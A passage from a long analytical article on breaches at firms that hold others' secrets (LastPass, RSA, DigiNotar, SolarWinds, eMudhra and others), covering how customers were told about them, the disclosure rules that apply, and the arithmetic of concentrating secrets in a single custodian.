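A thief with 100 cards could divide all these times by 100. The random words would still take too long to guess, and the common password is unsafe at any number of rounds. The number of rounds matters most for passwords of intermediate strength, where it can determine whether the attack is worth the cost of the electricity.

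LastPass told customers in December 2022 that guessing a master password would take "millions of years" if they had used its default settings. That estimate matches the bottom row of the table only if the password was random. A long password that a person made up, such as a football team followed by a year and an exclamation mark, may well belong in the top row.

The thief also had many vaults to choose from. Trying the 1,000 most common passwords on each of the 1.2 million UK vaults would take a single graphics card about 3.4 hours at 100,100 rounds. Someone looking for money could ignore most vaults and try more passwords on those that listed a cryptocurrency exchange among their websites.

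### Old accounts and new passwords

When the thefts happened in 2022, LastPass's default was 100,100 rounds, up from 5,000 before 2018. Many older accounts were still set to 5,000, so each guess against them took about one-twentieth as much computation.

LastPass could not raise the number of rounds from its servers alone. Changing the number produces a different key, so the customer's device has to decrypt the whole vault with the old key and re-encrypt it with the new one. LastPass's servers can't do this because only the customer has the master password. LastPass's software could still have done it automatically the next time each customer logged in. Leaving old accounts alone avoided the risk that a failed conversion would lock people out of their own passwords, but it also left their vaults easier to crack, a weakness nobody would notice until someone stole them.

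Choosing a stronger master password after the theft did not protect the stolen copy, which still opened with the old one. Adding key-derivation rounds or turning on multi-factor authentication afterwards did not protect it either. The multi-factor code protects the login to LastPass, but it is not used to calculate the key, and the thief did not need to log in.

The only effective response was to change what the vault contained, starting with the website passwords. But some customers had also saved the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet, or the recovery phrase from which a program can calculate it. Whoever has this key controls the money. The owner cannot change a wallet's key, so they have to create another wallet and move the money there before the thief takes it.

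### Evidence that thieves opened some vaults

The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the encrypted contents of a vault. That is weak evidence that nobody did, because only the thief can observe the guesses at a master password. If the thief then logs in to a website with the right password, or moves cryptocurrency with the right key, the activity looks like the owner's. The ICO was also investigating how LastPass had protected its data, not tracing stolen money.

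People who trace stolen money, however, have linked cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. Krebs on Security reported in March 2025 that US federal investigators had tied the theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency to it. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites the investigator ZachXBT, who found that hackers took $12.38 million from LastPass users on December 16 and 17, 2024. TRM Labs, a firm that analyzes cryptocurrency transactions, concluded that criminals were still opening stolen vaults in 2025, particularly those with weak master passwords. ThaiCERT's *The 2022 LastPass Data Breach Continues to Fuel Crypto Theft Through 2025* (2025) summarizes TRM Labs' findings and puts the number of stolen vaults worldwide at about 30 million.

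LastPass says it has seen no definitive proof that any of these thefts resulted from the breach.

Definitive evidence would probably require finding the opened vaults on a suspect's computer, but what the victims have in common can provide weaker, still useful evidence. LastPass had about 10% of the password manager market in a 2024 survey of US consumers cited by Scarlata and colleagues. If five unrelated people all used password managers and lost their cryptocurrency for reasons that had nothing to do with LastPass, the chance that all five used LastPass would be about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

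That calculation assumes that investigators picked the victims without knowing which password manager they used. An investigator who appeals for robbed LastPass customers will find some, because a company with tens of millions of users has customers who lose money in many ways. Some may also have fallen for phishing emails that used the stolen addresses, which would be a harm from the breach but would not mean that anyone had opened a vault.

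The timing of the thefts mildly supports the guessing theory. Thieves working through millions of vaults would open the weakest within days and keep opening others for years as they tried longer password lists or bought faster machines, but ordinary theft also goes on for years. Thieves have probably opened some of the vaults and emptied the wallets they found. The total stolen is much less certain, and adding up the published figures could count some thefts twice.

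The ICO's finding is consistent with this. Its notice concerns UK customers, and the thieves may not have opened the vault of any UK customer who complained. Only two people had complained to the ICO about the breach, although some 37,500 UK customers deleted their accounts in the year after LastPass announced the theft.

### The settlements

In December 2025 LastPass agreed to settle a class action in the United States. The LastPass settlement website describes an $8.2 million fund for customers generally and a separate pool of up to $16.25 million for people who lost cryptocurrency. Most customers could expect about $25, and those who could document their losses could receive more. A claimant to the cryptocurrency pool could receive up to $900,000, but 18 claims of that size would nearly exhaust the pool, and further claims would reduce everyone's share. The court scheduled a final approval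 hearing for July 14, 2026.

LastPass denied wrongdoing and disputed the plaintiffs' account of the breach, according to Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025). A company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial, so the settlement does not show that the stolen vaults caused the losses. But LastPass was prepared to set aside twice as much for cryptocurrency as for everything else, which suggests it took those claims seriously. An independent administrator has to validate each cryptocurrency claim, and may examine more evidence about individual thefts than anyone has so far.

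*Canadians have days left to claim up to $500* (Silvestre, 2026) reports that a court has approved a US$3 million Canadian settlement. According to Daily Hive's *A multimillion-dollar settlement was just approved*, claimants there can also seek compensation for stolen cryptocurrency and for up to five hours of wasted time at C$34.01 an hour.

### What a malicious server could do

The intruder of 2022 had a copy of the vaults but did not control the servers that customers' devices log in to. LastPass ran those servers in its own data centers and used the Amazon storage only for backups. Scarlata and colleagues studied what an intruder who controlled the servers could do to customers of LastPass and two competitors, Bitwarden and Dashlane. They assumed that such an intruder could make the server send any response to a customer's device.

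Researchers found 25 attacks: 12 on Bitwarden, seven on LastPass and six on Dashlane. Most of the attacks revealed passwords. The researchers also wrote programs to carry them out and check that they worked in practice.

The most serious attack on LastPass exploited a business feature that lets an administrator reset an employee's master password. When a customer logged in through the browser extension, the extension requested the administrators' public keys from the server, encrypted the customer's vault key with each of them, and sent the results back. The extension could not check whose public keys they were, so a malicious server could supply one of its own, decrypt the reply and open the entire vault after a single login. The extension followed this procedure even for customers who had no administrator.

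None of the three password managers had anything like website certificates to verify the public keys of administrators or of people a customer shared passwords with. An attacker could therefore also read passwords as customers shared them.

A malicious server could also undo the protection from repeated hashing. A device gets the number of rounds from the server before it calculates the key, and LastPass's software would accept a number as low as two. Testing each guess would then take three rounds, including the extra one for logging in, instead of 600,001. On the graphics card assumed above, the expected time to find a password of eight random letters and digits would fall from 2.7 years to seven minutes. A password of five random words would still take 135 years on one card, but only seven weeks on 1,000 cards.

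Another attack exploited the small icons that LastPass displays beside each saved website. LastPass now encrypts website addresses, so the customer's device decrypts each address and requests the matching icon from LastPass's server. Because nothing tied an encrypted entry to its place in the vault, the server could move an encrypted password into the address field. The device would then decrypt the password and send it to the server in the icon request.

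Bitwarden's server could obtain a customer's vault key when the customer accepted an invitation to join any organization, even an honest one. It could then use what it found to attack other members, and extend the attack to any of their other organizations that had account recovery switched on. One attack on Dashlane forced its software back to an older form of encryption, but required more than 126 days of repeated contact with the victim's device.

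These attacks are much harder to set up than the theft of a backup. heise online's *Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Based Password Managers* notes that they generally require complete control of the server and some action by the customer. Gaining control of the server is the harder part, since many of the attacks only require the customer to log in or open the vault. Scarlata and colleagues thought that most people were unlikely targets and knew of no case of the attacks being used, though they could not rule out that intelligence agencies already knew of them.

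They left out a simpler attack, in which the company's own software sends the master password to an intruder. They argued that a signed copy of such software would prove misconduct, so a vendor would take a great risk by releasing it. That is a good reason to expect restraint from a vendor, but a weaker reason to expect it from an intruder who has taken over the vendor's build server. SolarWinds, for example, unknowingly signed and released a malicious update.

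### How the vendors replied

The researchers told Bitwarden about the problems in January 2025, LastPass in June and Dashlane in August, and all three companies worked with them on fixes. LastPass did so after a three-week delay because the first report had gone into its spam folder. It later paid the researchers two rewards.

By the time of the paper, Bitwarden had dealt with four of its 12 attacks, including the one that used invitations, and had set a minimum of 5,000 rounds. It was working on most of the others. LastPass had fixed the leak through website icons. It told the researchers that it did not design its product to withstand a malicious server in general, but used other controls to reduce the risk. That choice is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with telling customers that nobody except them, "not even LastPass", can get at their vaults.

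Dashlane had blocked four of the six attacks against it by refusing the older encryption mode. It planned no fix for the other two, which let a server replay old changes to a vault or read passwords that customers shared.

All three companies worried that stricter encryption would leave some people unable to open their old vaults. The same concern helps explain why LastPass kept accounts with 5,000 rounds for so long. Scarlata and colleagues suggest releasing a separate program only to convert old vaults to the new format, so that the everyday software can stop accepting the old one.

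## How long each failure went unnoticed, and what customers were told

On September 15, 2022, LastPass told customers it had no evidence that its August break-in had "involved any access to customer data or encrypted password vaults". An intruder was copying the vaults that day and continued for another week, though LastPass did not know it yet. Some of the other firms knew much more than they told their customers.

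| Firm | Failure began | First noticed | Customers told | Scope admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | About March 3, 2011 | March 8, 2011, by an RSA administrator | March 17, 2011 | Partly, in June 2011 |
| DigiNotar | June 17, 2011 | July 19, 2011, by DigiNotar's routine test | August 30, 2011 | September 5, 2011, in Fox-IT's interim report |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 or earlier; malicious updates from March 2020 | Late 2020, by FireEye, a customer | December 13, 2020 | May 2021 |
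| LastPass | August 2022 | August 11 and October 15, 2022, through Amazon's alerts | August 25 (source code) and November 30, 2022 (customer information) | December 22, 2022 (vaults) |
| eMudhra | April 30, 2025 | October 17, 2026, by the researcher Wayne | October 20, 2026 | November 2026 |

RSA and DigiNotar detected their intruders themselves, RSA after about five days and DigiNotar after 32. Outsiders found the failures at SolarWinds and eMudhra, which had lasted much longer. SolarWinds told its customers one day after FireEye's call, and eMudhra made a public statement within about three days of Wayne's report. Customers waited longer when only the firm knew: nine days at RSA, 42 at DigiNotar, and 46 at LastPass (counting from Amazon's October alert). Firms seem to have disclosed failures sooner when someone else could have made them public, but five cases are too few to establish a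 rule, and a firm that discovers its own breach needs time to investigate.

A late or incomplete statement has three common explanations. The firm may not have known what had happened, it may have wanted to keep useful information from attackers, or it may have been protecting its business. More than one can apply to the same statement.

### RSA's two letters

In an open letter on March 17, 2011, RSA's Art Coviello told customers that the stolen information "does not enable a successful direct attack on any of our RSA SecurID customers". The letter, which did not mention seeds, said the information might still weaken customers' login protection "as part of a broader attack".

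RSA's letter did not make clear whether the codes still protected customers, which was the main thing they needed to know. Its wording is defensible if "direct attack" means logging in with the stolen data alone, since the thief also needed a user's PIN or password. According to WIRED's account, RSA staff had learned about two days earlier that intruders had reached the seeds, although they may not have been certain that the thieves could read them.

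Curry, RSA's security chief, recalled that someone in the legal department suggested the company didn't need to tell customers at all. Coviello slammed a fist on the table and insisted on telephoning every customer. He, Curry and the sales chief each made hundreds of the calls. RSA doesn't seem to have been trying to hide the breach, though this account comes from people defending their own conduct.

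In early June Coviello wrote again, confirming that attackers had used the stolen information in "an attempted broader attack on Lockheed Martin". The phrase "broader attack" came from the March letter, so RSA could say it had warned of this. Darknet's *RSA Finally Admits 40 Million SecurID Tokens Have Been Compromised* (2011), which quotes an Ars Technica report at length, took the June letter as proof that the March one was wrong. Both that reading and the headline go a little too far, since RSA had confirmed one attack and offered new tokens mainly to customers at high risk. But customers who took the March letter as reassurance had underestimated the danger.

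Coviello argued that a fuller account would have shown the hackers how to carry out further attacks. Critics replied that the hackers evidently knew how already, since they had attacked Lockheed, and that RSA's silence had only misled its customers. The Register had advised customers to assume that SecurID was broken.

The critics have the better argument about whether RSA should have said that seeds were stolen, because the thieves already knew this and other criminals could not use the news without the seeds. Coviello's reason would justify withholding some details, such as whether the thieves had the records linking seeds to customers. It also justified briefly delaying a description of the Flash flaw the intruders had used, because Adobe fixed it only a few days after RSA's announcement.

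RSA was more open about how the intruders got in than about what they took. Rashid (2011), in *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*, describes a panel at which the RSA executive Uri Rivner said that only four employees had received the malicious email and that it had gone into the junk folder. Rivner called opening such files "an end-user problem" but declined to specify what the thieves had stolen, and RSA had still not disclosed this publicly when the article appeared on June 17. The attack on Lockheed was public knowledge by then, and it is hard to see which attacker this silence could have hindered.

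Browser makers had a much better reason for secrecy in the eMudhra case than RSA did. RSA's silence gave defenders no head start, because the thieves already had the seeds. In the eMudhra case, hardly anyone knew that the keys were weak until October 2026, and anyone who learned it could calculate them in under a second. Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC on October 17 and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59. It waited until October 20 to announce the problem, while it worked with other root programs and the maintainers of other trust stores. Those three days gave people who could fix the problem a head start on those who might exploit it. Even then, Mozilla did not explain how the keys had been compromised, and nine minutes after the announcement another participant in its public forum asked whether other CAs might be vulnerable.

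### What the firms did not know

LastPass's September statement was literally accurate because it concerned only the break-in at the developer's laptop. Customers would naturally have read it as an assurance that their vaults were safe, which LastPass could not give because it had not ruled out a second break-in.

LastPass might have learned the truth sooner. When Amazon's service raised an alert on October 15, LastPass's security staff could not explain the activity and wrote to an email list for the cloud team. According to the ICO, everyone on the list except one LastPass director worked for GoTo, the business LastPass was separating from. The two sides were confused about who should investigate, so LastPass's security operations team did not hear of the alerts until November 2, 18 days later.

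On November 30, LastPass told customers that someone had gained access to "certain elements of our customers' information", without mentioning copied vaults. On December 15, Amazon confirmed that the database had been copied, and a week later LastPass announced that the intruder had copied a backup of customers' vaults. LastPass's statements roughly followed what it could confirm, so it is reasonable to attribute much of the delay to the company not yet knowing what had been copied.

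In its December 2022 statement, LastPass told customers who used its default settings, "There are no recommended actions that you need to take at this time." It warned that other customers might be at greater risk and should consider changing their saved passwords. But many older accounts had weaker settings that their owners had never chosen, and those owners could easily have stopped reading at the reassurance. LastPass did not publish detailed instructions for checking an account until March 1, 2023, more than two months later.

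eMudhra's ignorance lasted longer. In June 2025, Sectigo noticed that six revocation lists from new eMudhra CAs had invalid signatures. Mozilla's tracker contains the report eMudhra wrote at the time. Sectigo's first email, on June 3, went into quarantine and nobody read it. After a second email on June 5, eMudhra replaced the lists within about 12 hours and blamed staff who had selected the wrong key by hand.

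That explanation was correct but incomplete. eMudhra did not ask why each CA had two keys with nearly identical labels. It signed the new lists with the keys that matched the certificates, and those keys were weak. It also introduced an automatic check that each list's signature was valid before publication, but any list signed with a weak key would have passed. The people supervising eMudhra also missed the warning, and Mozilla closed the case in July after inviting final comments. The weak keys remained in place for another 15 months.

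eMudhra had missed a warning before. Mozilla Bugzilla (2024) records that a researcher wrote to its support queue late on August 31, 2024, about four certificates whose keys might be compromised. The support staff did not pass the message on promptly, and the responsible team learned of it about 11 hours later.

On October 19, 2026, two days after Wayne's report, eMudhra stated that its eight RSA CAs "went through a different path" in the script and were not affected. eMudhra later admitted that this was wrong, then revoked the CAs in November. According to The Hacker News, the company explained that its earlier answers reflected only what its teams had gathered by then. That may well be true, but the script was eMudhra's own, and someone could have read it through before ruling those keys out. If nobody had time, the company could have said that it was still checking.

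Okta, a US company that handles logins for thousands of organizations, first underestimated and then overestimated how a breach had affected its customers. In January 2022 it noticed suspicious activity in the account of a support engineer at Sitel, a contractor, but did not tell its customers. On March 22 Lapsus$, the group behind the Nvidia theft, published screenshots from the intrusion. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, first said that the service had not been breached and that customers did not need to do anything. He later said that the intruders might have reached the data of up to 366 customers. In April Okta reduced the figure to two. The company admitted that it had made a mistake in January by not pressing Sitel for more information when it did not know the extent of the problem there.

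Two Okta customers reported suspicious activity to the company in 2023, 1Password on September 29 and BeyondTrust on October 2. Okta disclosed a breach of its support system on October 20. In early November it said that the intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Later that month it announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly all the system's users. Okta's investigators had underestimated the theft because they reran the intruder's report with a filter the intruder had not used.

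These reversals are a fair reason to present early figures as provisional, but not to delay telling customers. A customer who knows its provider has been breached can look for unusual logins or replace a password before anyone has an exact count.

### What DigiNotar knew in July 2011

DigiNotar knew about its breach for more than a month before it told browser makers or the public. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, its staff found false certificates on July 19 and a script containing a message from the intruder the next day. On July 27, an outside security firm reported that intruders had compromised a web server and a CA server. On July 28, DigiNotar learned that someone at an address in Iran had checked the status of one of the false certificates. At that point, it believed it had contained the incident.

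DigiNotar did not know about the false Google certificate or that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers. Its parent, VASCO, said an outside audit had concluded that every false certificate had been revoked. But DigiNotar knew that an intruder had issued hundreds of certificates for other people's websites and somebody in Iran had at least one of them. Comodo had reported a much smaller incident to browser makers that March.

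A private warning to the browser makers could have helped people in Iran and would hardly have helped the attacker, who already had the certificates. Large-scale interception began on August 4, a week after DigiNotar learned about the Iranian address. If browser makers had removed DigiNotar's root in that week, an updated browser would have rejected the Google certificate even though nobody knew its serial number. They might have decided against removal, and many people would not have updated in time, but they could not make that decision because DigiNotar had not warned them.

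DigiNotar had a business reason to keep quiet, because removal from the browsers would end its website-certificate business and could endanger its government work. No published record shows that its managers stayed silent for this reason. They may have believed that the problem was over, and they had a strong incentive to believe it. DigiNotar formally reported the intrusion to the police on September 5, the day the Dutch state published Fox-IT's interim findings.

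eMudhra's statement to investors in October 2026 also shows signs of commercial concern. Korgaonkar (2026), in *eMudhra tanks 20%; why IT-enabled services stock sank in Wednesday's trade?*, reports the company as saying that the weak keys "could possibly be reverse-engineered with AI-assisted techniques". The wording suggests a difficult and uncertain attack. In fact Wayne had already used all eight keys, and finding them required no special technique.

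eMudhra also told investors that it had created the keys in HSMs certified to a US government standard. It later disclosed that staff had switched off the mode that enforces the standard while they rehearsed the transfer. The assurance that no intruder had compromised its infrastructure was probably true, but the keys were no safer for it.

eMudhra's share price fell 37% in two trading sessions after a cybersecurity advisory (The Sentinel, *eMudhra Shares Plunge 37% in Two Sessions Following Cybersecurity Advisory*, 2026). Other reports put the fall at 40%, probably by adding two daily falls of 20%, which together reduce a price by 36%. eMudhra could not have avoided the fall by staying silent, because browser makers and researchers were publishing the facts. A firm that alone knows of its failure may hope to avoid such a fall by saying nothing.

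### The European 24-hour rule

European law now gives a firm like DigiNotar much less time to disclose a breach. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, as amended in 2024, a trust-service provider has 24 hours after becoming aware of a breach with a significant impact to notify its national supervisor, the affected people it can identify and, if it is in the public interest, the public. The original 2014 regulation applied the 24-hour limit only to notifying authorities, and required notice to affected customers "without undue delay".

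The NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, also requires trust-service providers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Most other firms have 72 hours to send the full notification, but must send an early warning within the first 24. A final report is normally due a month later. Under these rules DigiNotar would have had to notify the authorities by July 20, 2011, two weeks before the mass interception began.

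The deadline would have done little to shorten the other delays. It runs from when the provider becomes aware of a breach, so eMudhra could have complied and still left its weak keys in use for more than 17 months. The legal term "trust service" covers certificates and electronic signatures but not login tokens or password vaults, so these duties would not have applied to RSA or LastPass.

British data protection law gave LastPass 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, the ICO, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. LastPass reported it on November 30, 2022, just within the limit if counted from November 27, when it said it had detected the unusual activity. Its security team had learned of Amazon's alerts on November 2, four weeks before the report, but an unexplained alert does not necessarily mean that a company knows customer data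 is affected. The ICO fined LastPass for its security failings, not for reporting late.

The same law requires a company to tell customers directly if a breach is likely to put them at high risk, unless encryption has made the data unreadable to the thief. LastPass told the ICO in November that it did not expect a high risk, because customers' passwords were encrypted. Whether the exception applied depended on the strength of each customer's master password, which neither LastPass nor the ICO could check.

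Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the European duties work. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes annual totals of trust-service incidents but does not normally name the firms, so the reports cannot be compared with what customers heard. The totals also omit breaches that nobody reported. Each EU country has to write the NIS2 directive into its own law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 countries that had not fully done so. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing data protection law so that firms would have to report a breach to the regulator only if the risk is high, and would have 96 hours to do so.

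For website CAs, the browser makers' rules have produced more visible results. A CA must explain its failures on a public tracker, where anyone can question it, and the browsers can remove it if its answers are poor. eMudhra revoked its RSA CAs after discussions with the root programs. But this process catches missed deadlines more easily than misunderstood faults. Mozilla's tracker has a separate report about an eMudhra CA certificate created on April 30, 2025, the day of the faulty key ceremony, which the company published two days late.

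### The SEC's rule and the SolarWinds cases

A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2023 requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay, describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and update the filing if required information was missing.

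The rule addresses the argument Coviello made in 2011. A company may leave out technical details that would interfere with its response, but it cannot withhold the incident itself to keep information from attackers. The Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

Microsoft's disclosure in January 2024 shows that the rule can get word of an intrusion to investors and customers quickly, but before its full extent is known. Microsoft detected Russian intruders in its corporate email on January 12 and filed a notice on January 19, four business days later allowing for a public holiday, although it had not decided whether the incident was material. In March it added that the intruders had used what they found to reach some of its source code and internal systems.

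Materiality to investors is also a poor measure of danger to customers. EMC's charge of $66.3 million for the RSA breach was about 1.4% of its revenue that quarter, and DigiNotar's website certificates earned VASCO almost nothing. Either parent company might reasonably have judged its incident immaterial at first. The rule also doesn't apply to companies without US-listed securities, such as the privately owned LastPass.

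Bank associations asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the rule, arguing that early disclosure can interfere with investigations and that extortionists use it to pressure victims. There is some evidence for the second point, since in November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had not disclosed the attack, although the rule was not yet in force.

In October 2024 the SEC used older rules against misleading statements to penalize four companies whose systems the SolarWinds attackers had entered. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Unisys had described such intrusions as hypothetical risks when it knew it had suffered two. Avaya had said that the attackers accessed a limited number of emails, but not that they also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

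Mimecast's case most resembles those of the trust providers because the company protects other organizations' email. It disclosed the intrusion but, according to the SEC, did not say that the attackers had accessed encrypted credentials for about 31,000 customers and taken much of the source code for some products. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the penalties. They thought the SEC was second-guessing victims over details that investors would not have considered important. That objection is plausible for some of the omitted details, but Mimecast's customers would surely have wanted to know about the credentials.

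In October 2023, the SEC accused SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, of fraud, partly over a statement on the company's website about its security practices and partly over its notice to investors on December 14, 2020. SolarWinds said in the notice that the malicious code could potentially let an attacker compromise a customer's server. The SEC argued that this was misleading because the company knew such a compromise had already happened.

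A Justice Department office and the security firm Palo Alto Networks had each reported suspicious activity involving Orion during 2020, but SolarWinds had not found the cause. The SEC alleged that when Palo Alto Networks asked whether anyone else had seen something similar, a SolarWinds employee falsely said no and then admitted the lie to a colleague. If so, the employee withheld a link between the two reports that could have helped investigators find the backdoor weeks earlier.

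In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the December notice. SolarWinds had written the notice two days after learning of the backdoor, and the judge found that it conveyed how serious the attack was. The ruling gives companies some room to publish an early, incomplete account without fear that a court will judge it by what they learned later.

The judge let the fraud claim over the website statement continue. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had advertised strong passwords and strict access controls while its staff were documenting serious weaknesses in both. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but on November 20 the SEC dropped the case and cannot sue again over the same claims. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. As a result, no court decided whether SolarWinds had misled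 investors about its security before the attack.

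## What the cases share, and which custody designs limit the damage

RSA, DigiNotar and LastPass held different secrets and told their customers different things about losing them, but intruders got past their defenses in similar ways. Each firm had protected its most important secret well but left a convenient way around that protection. The table compares these three with four other cases. A dash means only that published accounts do not show the failure.

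| Case | Exception in a barrier | Key left usable | Secret kept too long | Machine with wide access | Weak logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | One server allowed through the firewall | – | Seeds already delivered | Server with hundreds of users' credentials | – |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Firewall rules linking segments | Signing keys left active | – | Workstation that could reach the CA servers | Stored on the CA servers |
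| SolarWinds, 2020 | – | – | – | Customers' Orion servers | Stored on customers' login servers |
| LastPass, 2022 | Work vault opened on a home computer | – | – | A senior engineer's computer | Evidence on a laptop the intruder controlled |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Consumer keys accepted for business mail | Key due to retire in 2021 | – | – | Mostly deleted after 30 days |
| DigiCert, 2026 | Support view that showed customers' codes | – | – | Support analysts' computers | – |
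| eMudhra, 2026 | HSM's restricted mode switched off | Weak keys valid until 2040 | – | – | Unreliable files on the ceremony computer |

Most of the exceptions had a business reason. RSA had to get seeds out of its warehouse to sell tokens, and DigiNotar had to get applications to its CA servers. Neither company could have stayed in business with a barrier that let nothing through, so a better test of a design is how much can pass before somebody notices. RSA's connected server normally made 36 requests in nine hours. A limit of ten times that would have allowed the intruders 360 requests in the same period, instead of tens of millions.

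After the DigiNotar compromise, Fox-IT advised physically separating vital systems from the internet wherever possible. RSA's executives believed they had done this, so the advice is of little use unless someone checks the separation. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also recommended regular break-in tests by different teams, and a firewall operator who is not the system administrator. They reasoned that an administrator wants to give colleagues a pleasant working environment, while a firewall operator wants as few openings as possible. A separate firewall operator might have refused some of DigiNotar's 156 firewall rules.

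"An exception in a barrier" is a broad category, though, because once investigators know an intruder's route, they can nearly always describe some part of it as an exception. The columns for keys and stored secrets are narrower and therefore more informative. DigiNotar left its keys active and Microsoft stopped replacing old ones, apparently because both preferred uninterrupted service to protection against a theft that might never happen.

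### The cases that fit badly

eMudhra belongs in the table only loosely, because it had no intruder. Its weak keys came from a rehearsal that staff had approved, and stronger locks or better-trained guards would not have helped. An employee's account, which Hochstein quotes, adds that only one of the CAs created for export ever went into production. eMudhra therefore took on most of this risk for CAs that nobody was using. It could have avoided the failure by creating the keys when customers needed them, or caught it by having someone outside the ceremony test the results.

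SolarWinds also fits poorly with the other cases, because its signing key was not compromised. Most ways of guarding a key would not have stopped the malicious update, though they matter for the token-signing keys that the intruders later copied from customers' servers.

### One custodian or a thousand separate holders

Suppose a thousand firms each hold one secret, and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year. On average they lose

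1,000 × 0.01 = 10 secrets a year.

If the losses are independent, the number will usually fall between 4 and 16, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. Now suppose all thousand firms give their secrets to one custodian, which also has a 1% chance of a breach. The average is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 secrets a year,

exactly as before. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the remaining year everybody does.

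Each firm still has a 1% chance of losing its secret, so a firm that thinks only of itself has no reason to object. Concentration is worse overall only if a thousand simultaneous losses do more than a thousand times the harm of one. They often do, because a supplier can replace only so many secrets at a time. Suppose it can replace 50 a week. With separate holders, losses arrive one at a time and each affected firm is exposed for perhaps a week, for a total of about ten firm-weeks a year. After a breach at the custodian, the supplier needs 20 weeks to serve everyone, and the average firm waits about ten. That is 10,000 firm-weeks of exposure, or an expected 100 a year given the 1% chance of a breach.

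In this example a simultaneous loss is ten times as harmful per firm. If q is the risk a firm faces alone, p the custodian's risk and m this multiplier, the custodian is the better choice for the group when

p × m < q.

If q is 1% and m is 10, the custodian has to get its risk below 0.1%. RSA had a large m because it could not quickly replace 40 million tokens. DigiNotar also had a large m because its government customers all needed new certificates in the same few weeks.

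But m can also be below one. In 2023, for example, Microsoft cut off forged tokens for every customer by invalidating one key. A single custodian can also afford a thorough investigation, which a thousand small firms could not each afford.

A tenfold improvement in security is quite plausible for a small business that would otherwise keep its keys in an ordinary file, but less so for a company like Lockheed Martin, which caught intruders that few other RSA customers would have noticed. This difference is lost in an average. For example, a thousand firms with an average risk of 1% might consist of 900 careless ones at 1.1% and 100 careful ones at 0.1%. A custodian at 0.5% would more than halve the risk for the careless firms and multiply it by five for the careful ones.

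Customers can rarely find out what p is, and a good reputation is a poor guide. Before RSA said what it had lost, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, considered what it might have been in *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011). He listed a stolen database of token keys as one possibility, but he thought that danger was too obvious for such a sophisticated company to have mishandled and suspected a theft of source code instead. RSA's own staff later said the intruders had gone after the seeds.

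### How a larger prize attracts stronger attackers

The custodian's risk depends partly on who wants the secrets, though the arithmetic so far treats it as fixed. Suppose a stolen secret is worth $10,000 to a criminal and breaking into one ordinary firm costs $20,000. A criminal motivated by money would not attack the firm for one secret. A custodian with a thousand such secrets holds $10 million worth, so attacking it would be profitable even if it cost $2 million, a hundred times as much as attacking the firm.

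The custodian also has more money for defense. If 1,000 customers each pay $1,000 a year for security, it can spend $1 million. Both the prize and the budget grow in proportion to the number of customers, so the outcome depends on whether doubling the budget also doubles the cost of an attack. It may for attacks on equipment such as HSMs. It probably doesn't for attacks that need only one of several hundred employees to open a malicious attachment, since a bigger firm also has more employees.

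Spies, who do not need to make money from an attack, have shown a particular interest in custodians. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group behind Operation Aurora had tried to find the source code for account logins, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where organizations managed their keys for login cookies. Such research takes a lot of effort and makes sense mainly when the target gives access to many others.

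Small customers are therefore exposed to attacks aimed at large ones. A regional bank that used SecurID tokens in 2011 was probably of no interest to people who wanted fighter-plane designs, but RSA kept its seeds in the same warehouse as Lockheed's. The thieves may never have used the bank's seeds, so sharing a custodian probably raised the bank's risk of losing a secret more than its risk of a break-in. The bank still had to lengthen PINs, watch for odd logins and perhaps buy new tokens.

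### Which remedy would have changed which case

**Deleting secrets after delivery** would have helped most at RSA. Suppose tokens last four years, sales are steady, and the manufacturer erases each seed 30 days after shipping it. A thief would then find about 2% of the seeds in use, or about 800,000 instead of 40 million. Intruders who stayed for months could collect more as new seeds passed through.

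The cost falls on customers who lose their own copy. Bellovin understood why both sides would be tempted to have the vendor keep a backup, and thought that any such backup should be encrypted and offline, behind strong physical controls. He also pointed to a design in which deletion would achieve nothing. A manufacturer could calculate each seed from a master secret and the token's serial number:

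seed = G(master secret, serial number),

where G is a hash function. It could then erase every seed and still recreate them all, and so could anyone who stole the master secret. There is no evidence that RSA worked this way.

**Customer-held keys** were already in place at LastPass. The ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025) notes that the contents of the vaults stayed encrypted even after the theft. RSA's customers had a smaller protection of this sort. In a note reproduced by Securology (2011), RSA told them that an attacker needed several pieces of information, some of which, such as the user's PIN, RSA never held.

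Customer-held keys make each customer responsible for a secret again, which brings back the separate risks in the first half of the arithmetic. Some customers will choose a password that a thief can guess, and others will forget theirs and lose their data. The method also suits storage better than services that have to read the data. If the State Department had encrypted its mail with a key that Microsoft never saw, the attackers' forged tokens would have given them only unreadable messages, but Microsoft could not have searched that mail or filtered it for spam.

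**Short lifetimes** for keys and certificates would have prevented the Microsoft intrusion of 2023, which depended on a key from 2016. An intruder who still has access can take the next key, so short lifetimes help most after the intruder has left.

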